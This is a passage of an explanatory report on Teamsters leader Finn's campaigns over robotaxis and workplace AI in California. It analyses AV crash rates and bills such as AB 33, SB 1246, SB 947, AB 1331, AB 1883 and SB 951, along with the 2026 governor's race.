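At the rates in the insurers' study, ten million miles of driving would lead to about 3 injury crashes with Waymo's cars and about 15 with human drivers. If those rates held for the trips in question, a rule that kept people at the wheel to save their jobs would lead to about 12 more injury crashes per ten million miles. Finn would have to argue that the jobs are worth the extra injuries, or look for another way to protect drivers, such as paying them from the companies' savings. He would probably also lose some of the firefighters and parents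 who now support him.

His members have a limited stake in robotaxis. Joint Council 7 represents people in delivery, freight, sanitation, bus driving and many other trades. He told Petrow-Cohen that the stakes "get even higher" with trucks and delivery vehicles. Robotaxis matter to the union partly because each approval makes it harder to argue that larger vehicles need a person aboard.

### Three bills

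In 2024 the Teamsters backed Assembly Bill 3061, which would have made companies report collisions, traffic violations, assaults and harassment involving their vehicles to the DMV. It also covered disengagements, when the automated system stops driving. Finn urged Governor Newsom to sign it in a Teamsters statement that was mostly about trucking jobs. Hawkins reports in *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law* that Newsom vetoed it but signed another bill on how autonomous vehicles should deal with crashes and first responders. The veto was a loss for anyone who wants to test Finn's safety claims, because a statewide record of traffic violations would have covered incidents that crash data miss, such as the school-bus cases.

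Senate Bill 915, also from 2024, would have let cities and counties decide whether and how robotaxis could operate on their streets, but it never became law. The bill was in line with Finn's complaint that the CPUC had overruled San Francisco's officials. Its weakness was that a robotaxi crossing several cities in one trip might have faced several sets of rules.

Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, wrote Senate Bill 1246, and SEIU sponsored it with support from police and firefighters' groups. Theresa Rutherford, the president of SEIU 1021, argued in the union's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* that "first responders should not be roadside assistance to AV corporations' fleets." Newsom approved the bill on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

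The law addresses the failures during the blackout. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough capacity to handle many remote sessions at once and must send a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask. If a whole fleet fails, they must tell local authorities where the cars are. They must also report their response times to the DMV every quarter, and cities and counties can sue over certain violations. Cortese's office says penalties apply when a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

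The law does very little for drivers. It neither requires a person in the car nor limits the number of robotaxis. It does create some work, because technicians have to be close by and remote drivers must be in the United States with a license valid in California. An earlier version, summarized by LegiPlex, would also have required the remote assistants who advise the cars to be in the country, and would have set a minimum number of remote operators based on the size of the fleet.

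The new rules take effect on July 1, 2028. Waymo already operates in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and was preparing in 2026 to enter San Diego, so its fleet could be much larger by the time the state can enforce the rules.

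## Which state AI laws has his union backed, and what do they do?

On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed three laws that the Teamsters had co-sponsored, which in California means the union helped propose and promote the bills. The laws limit how employers use software to discipline, fire and monitor workers. None stops an employer from replacing a worker with a machine, which is Finn's main complaint. Assembly Bill 33 would have kept a person in every delivery vehicle, but it stalled in the state Senate.

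### The delivery bill

In December 2024, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Democratic majority leader of the Assembly, introduced AB 33, which would have banned deliveries without a human safety operator. Unlike the earlier truck bills, it set no minimum weight, so it would have covered small vans too. The last version, in GovBuddy's *AB 33* (2025), set penalties for companies of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. It would also have let the DMV suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that kept breaking the rule.

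Even if the vehicles had proved safe, the ban would have stayed in place until the legislature passed a new law allowing driverless permits. The DMV would have had until 2031, or five years after testing began if that was later, to report to the legislature on safety and jobs. Legislators intended to hold a hearing on the report, and the DMV would then have had to wait at least another year before issuing a permit. The bill would also have made the DMV consult the state's labor agency about displaced workers.

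Finn presented AB 33 as a fight over who profits from automation. In an April statement from the Teamsters (2025), he said companies were obviously investing in autonomous vehicles to raise profits "at the expense of public safety and middle-class careers". After the Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 in late May, Finn called California "the front line of the war against Big Tech billionaires" and said the outcome would affect millions of workers elsewhere, according to the Teamsters. A release from the office of the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025), described it more mildly as a chance to innovate while protecting the public and workers' livelihoods.

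The union had announced its endorsement in March 2025 together with the joint council's Tulchin Research poll. In the poll, 79 percent of voters supported safety operators, 84 percent were concerned about job losses, and 86 percent thought Big Tech companies have too much power and wanted more done to stand up for consumers and workers, Air Freight News' *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* (2025) reports.

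The announcement gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the exact questions, so readers can't calculate the margin of error or tell whether the pollster mentioned drawbacks such as more expensive deliveries. The 86 percent result also combines two claims, and a voter who cared only about standing up for consumers might have agreed with both. The 79 percent result is closest to AB 33, although it covers all self-driving trucks and the bill covered only deliveries to the door. That majority is large enough that it would probably remain if the question were more neutral, but it might shrink.

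The union's estimate of the jobs at stake also warrants caution, because the union said in its announcement that driverless delivery threatened to displace hundreds of thousands of Californians, while the bill's findings mentioned "thousands".

### Why the union set the bill aside

On September 9, 2025, the Senate moved AB 33 to its inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. Ventura (2025) reported in the POLITICO article *Newsom signs Teamsters-backed labor bill aimed at Trump-proofing union issues* that the Teamsters had decided to put their full support behind AB 288, a bill about union rights. Newsom signed AB 288 on September 30, 2025.

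AB 288, a new California law, was due to let workers take a case to a state board if the National Labor Relations Board had not responded for six months. The federal board handles disputes over union elections and illegal retaliation at private companies. The law was a response to that board having too few members to make decisions after President Trump's administration fired some of them. The California Senate's *AB 288* (2025) lists a Teamsters council among the sponsors. In a Teamsters statement (2025), Finn called the bill "a game-changer" and accused Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, of flouting federal law. The union was trying to get Amazon to recognize it at a San Francisco warehouse.

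The choice made sense for a union because Newsom had already vetoed two bills that required human operators and might well veto a third, while AB 288 could help the Teamsters gain members and bargain over technology directly. Finn told POLITICO's newsletter California Decoded that the union would bring AB 33 back the next year and get the strongest version signed "no matter how long it takes".

That did not happen in 2026. In June, LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) still listed the move to the inactive file as the bill's last action. The legislature's two-year session ended in August, so AB 33 appears to have died, and the union would need a new bill in 2027.

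### When software recommends a dismissal

Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), by Senator Jerry McNerney, is the most important of the three laws that the Teamsters co-sponsored. It covers automated decision systems, which are software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human decisions about people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists itself and the Teamsters as co-sponsors, but McNerney's office names only the federation.

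Suppose a warehouse's software compares workers' scanner records and flags one of them for dismissal because she handled fewer packages than almost all of her colleagues. The employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives the flag. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets out these rules:

| Weight given to the flag | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| It is the sole basis | Not dismiss her, because the law forbids relying solely on software |
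| It is the primary basis | Have a person corroborate it, give her written notice with the decision, and describe the data about her if she asks |
| It is a lesser factor | Nothing extra at the time, but be ready to prove that the flag was not the primary basis if the state brings a case |

The middle case is the most demanding. The reviewer can look at the scanner records or at other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer learns that the employer had moved her to heavy freight for those two weeks, the flag is misleading and the employer may not use it. If the evidence supports the flag, the employer can dismiss her the same day. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result, and must name someone she can contact.

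This check can miss data errors, because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a faulty scanner missed a third of her packages, the records would wrongly support her low score. A reviewer who also talked to her supervisor might catch the error, but the law does not require that.

The law also does not define "primarily". A manager who reads the flag, glances at the worker's file and fires her could sincerely say that the flag was only one factor. The worker would then get no notice and might never learn about the software. The rule on proof helps her only after someone has shown that the employer used such a system. Employers can reasonably complain about the wording too, since they can't be sure in advance which dismissals need a notice. Their safest course is to check every flag and send the notice every time.

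Jerry McNerney's office reports in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* that the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, but workers cannot sue on their own. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counts as one violation, an employer would owe $10,000 for 20 of them, a small sum for a large warehouse company. The cost could be higher if a case reaches court, where the state can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

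SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers state and local government as well as private employers, so it will apply to many of the public workers Finn represents. It exempts some aircraft and defense work where federal rules or contracts make the software necessary. A union can waive the law in its contract, but only if the waiver is explicit and the contract covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from management by algorithm. A Teamsters local could use this clause to replace the state's rules with stricter ones.

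### What changed after the veto

The legislature passed an earlier version, Senate Bill 7, in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected to its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell. SB 947 addresses that objection by requiring notice only to a person the employer has disciplined or fired, and only when software was the primary basis for the decision.

Legislators narrowed SB 947 further during 2026. The bill Jerry McNerney introduced would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. The final law bans prediction only when an employer uses it to act against workers for exercising their legal rights. Legislators also cut workers' right to sue for damages from the bill, and workers will get a description of their data instead of a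 copy covering the past 12 months, according to successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Earlier versions also covered "deactivation", which is when an app company cuts off a driver's access to work. The final version drops deactivation from the main rules and protects "employees" rather than "workers". Uber and Lyft treat most of their drivers as contractors, so these drivers probably gain nothing from the law. The clause on proof still mentions deactivation, which may lead to legal disputes.

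Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, said companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the federation's package of bills. The companies did not stop it, but the final version of SB 947 requires much less of employers than the first.

### Bathrooms, emotions and brain signals

The other two laws cover surveillance. Assembly Bill 1331 (AB 1331) bars employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms unless a court orders it. Employees may leave tracking devices outside, except when other laws require them to stay available during a break. An employer can still make them carry a badge or personal alarm for identification or safety if the device does not detect or record audio or video and has no built-in AI, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026).

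The law also lets employers check when someone enters and leaves a bathroom, so a warehouse could apparently still time a worker's breaks and feed those times into the software that flags people for dismissal. The 2025 version would have protected workers more by banning monitoring in off-duty areas generally, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 1331* (2025).

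Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state. A call center could not score its staff on how cheerful they sound. The bill also forbids using these tools to collect neural data, which are measurements of activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. A version from May 2026 would also have restricted facial recognition and conclusions drawn from how a person walks, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026).

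The final text of this law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), still allows employers to use surveillance tools to ensure safety. A camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep is probably legal, because drowsiness is not an emotion and the purpose is safety. It is less clear whether a camera could look for anger to prevent road rage, because the text does not specify whether the safety clause overrides the ban on reading emotions.

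Both surveillance laws carry penalties of up to $500 per violation and have exemptions similar to those in SB 947 for aircraft and defense work. Neither sets its own start date, so both take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Notice of a layoff

Newsom signed a fourth workplace law, Senate Bill 951, the same day. The Labor Federation sponsored it without the Teamsters. It requires employers to disclose jobs lost to automation, and it is the only one of the four laws that deals directly with those losses.

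California already required employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, which means laying off at least 50 employees within 30 days at a site that employs 75 or more people. Under SB 951, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must also say how many people are losing their jobs to automation, their occupations and locations, the tasks that automation will take over and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries of these notices.

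Suppose a delivery company with 60 drivers at an 80-employee depot buys driverless vans. It must send the notice if it lays off all 60 drivers in one month, but not if it lays off ten a month for six months. SB 951 doesn't require it to keep any drivers in either case, whereas AB 33 would have required it to keep a person in every van.

SB 951 also does little about employers hiring fewer young people, the change that researchers have found most often so far. An earlier version would have made companies announce when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The enacted law instead calls for the state's Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and the report may recommend such a requirement. The published notices and the report could still give Finn and his opponents better evidence about which jobs are disappearing.

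### Where California did bar replacement

The laws the Teamsters won regulate how employers treat their workers but let them decide how many they need. If software chose whom to lay off, SB 947 might require a person to check the choices, but nobody would have to justify the layoff itself. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) quotes Newsom saying that AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families". That sounds close to Finn's view, but Newsom had vetoed the bills that would have kept drivers in autonomous trucks.

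He accepted stricter rules for education earlier in September 2026, when he signed Senate Bill 928, which bars the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and Assembly Bill 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Unions representing the faculty and teachers sponsored the bills. These laws show that a ban on replacement can pass in California, at least where the employer is public and no company loses a product it wants to sell. They are closer to what Finn wants than SB 947 is, and Finn could seek similar rules for the city and county workers in his union.

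### The next governor

Teamsters California endorsed Katie Porter, a former Democratic congresswoman, for governor in September 2025. In a joint statement, Finn and Chris Griswold said Porter would preserve good jobs and resist "Big Tech's assault on workers' livelihoods" (Teamsters, 2025). Porter did not reach the general election. Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, beat the Republican Steve Hilton on November 3, 2026 (KQED, 2026).

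Becerra made few policy commitments during the campaign, as CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026) notes. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, endorsed him in June. He thanked it in a statement (Xavier Becerra's campaign, 2026) and said businesses needed a governor who would "cut through the red tape". In September, he had no firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

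Becerra was more definite after the election. When Newsom published recommendations on AI safety in November, Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The recommendations call for independent oversight of AI developers, enforceable safety standards and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. A delivery company could replace all its drivers without breaking any such rule, so his promise gives little indication of whether he would sign a new version of AB 33.
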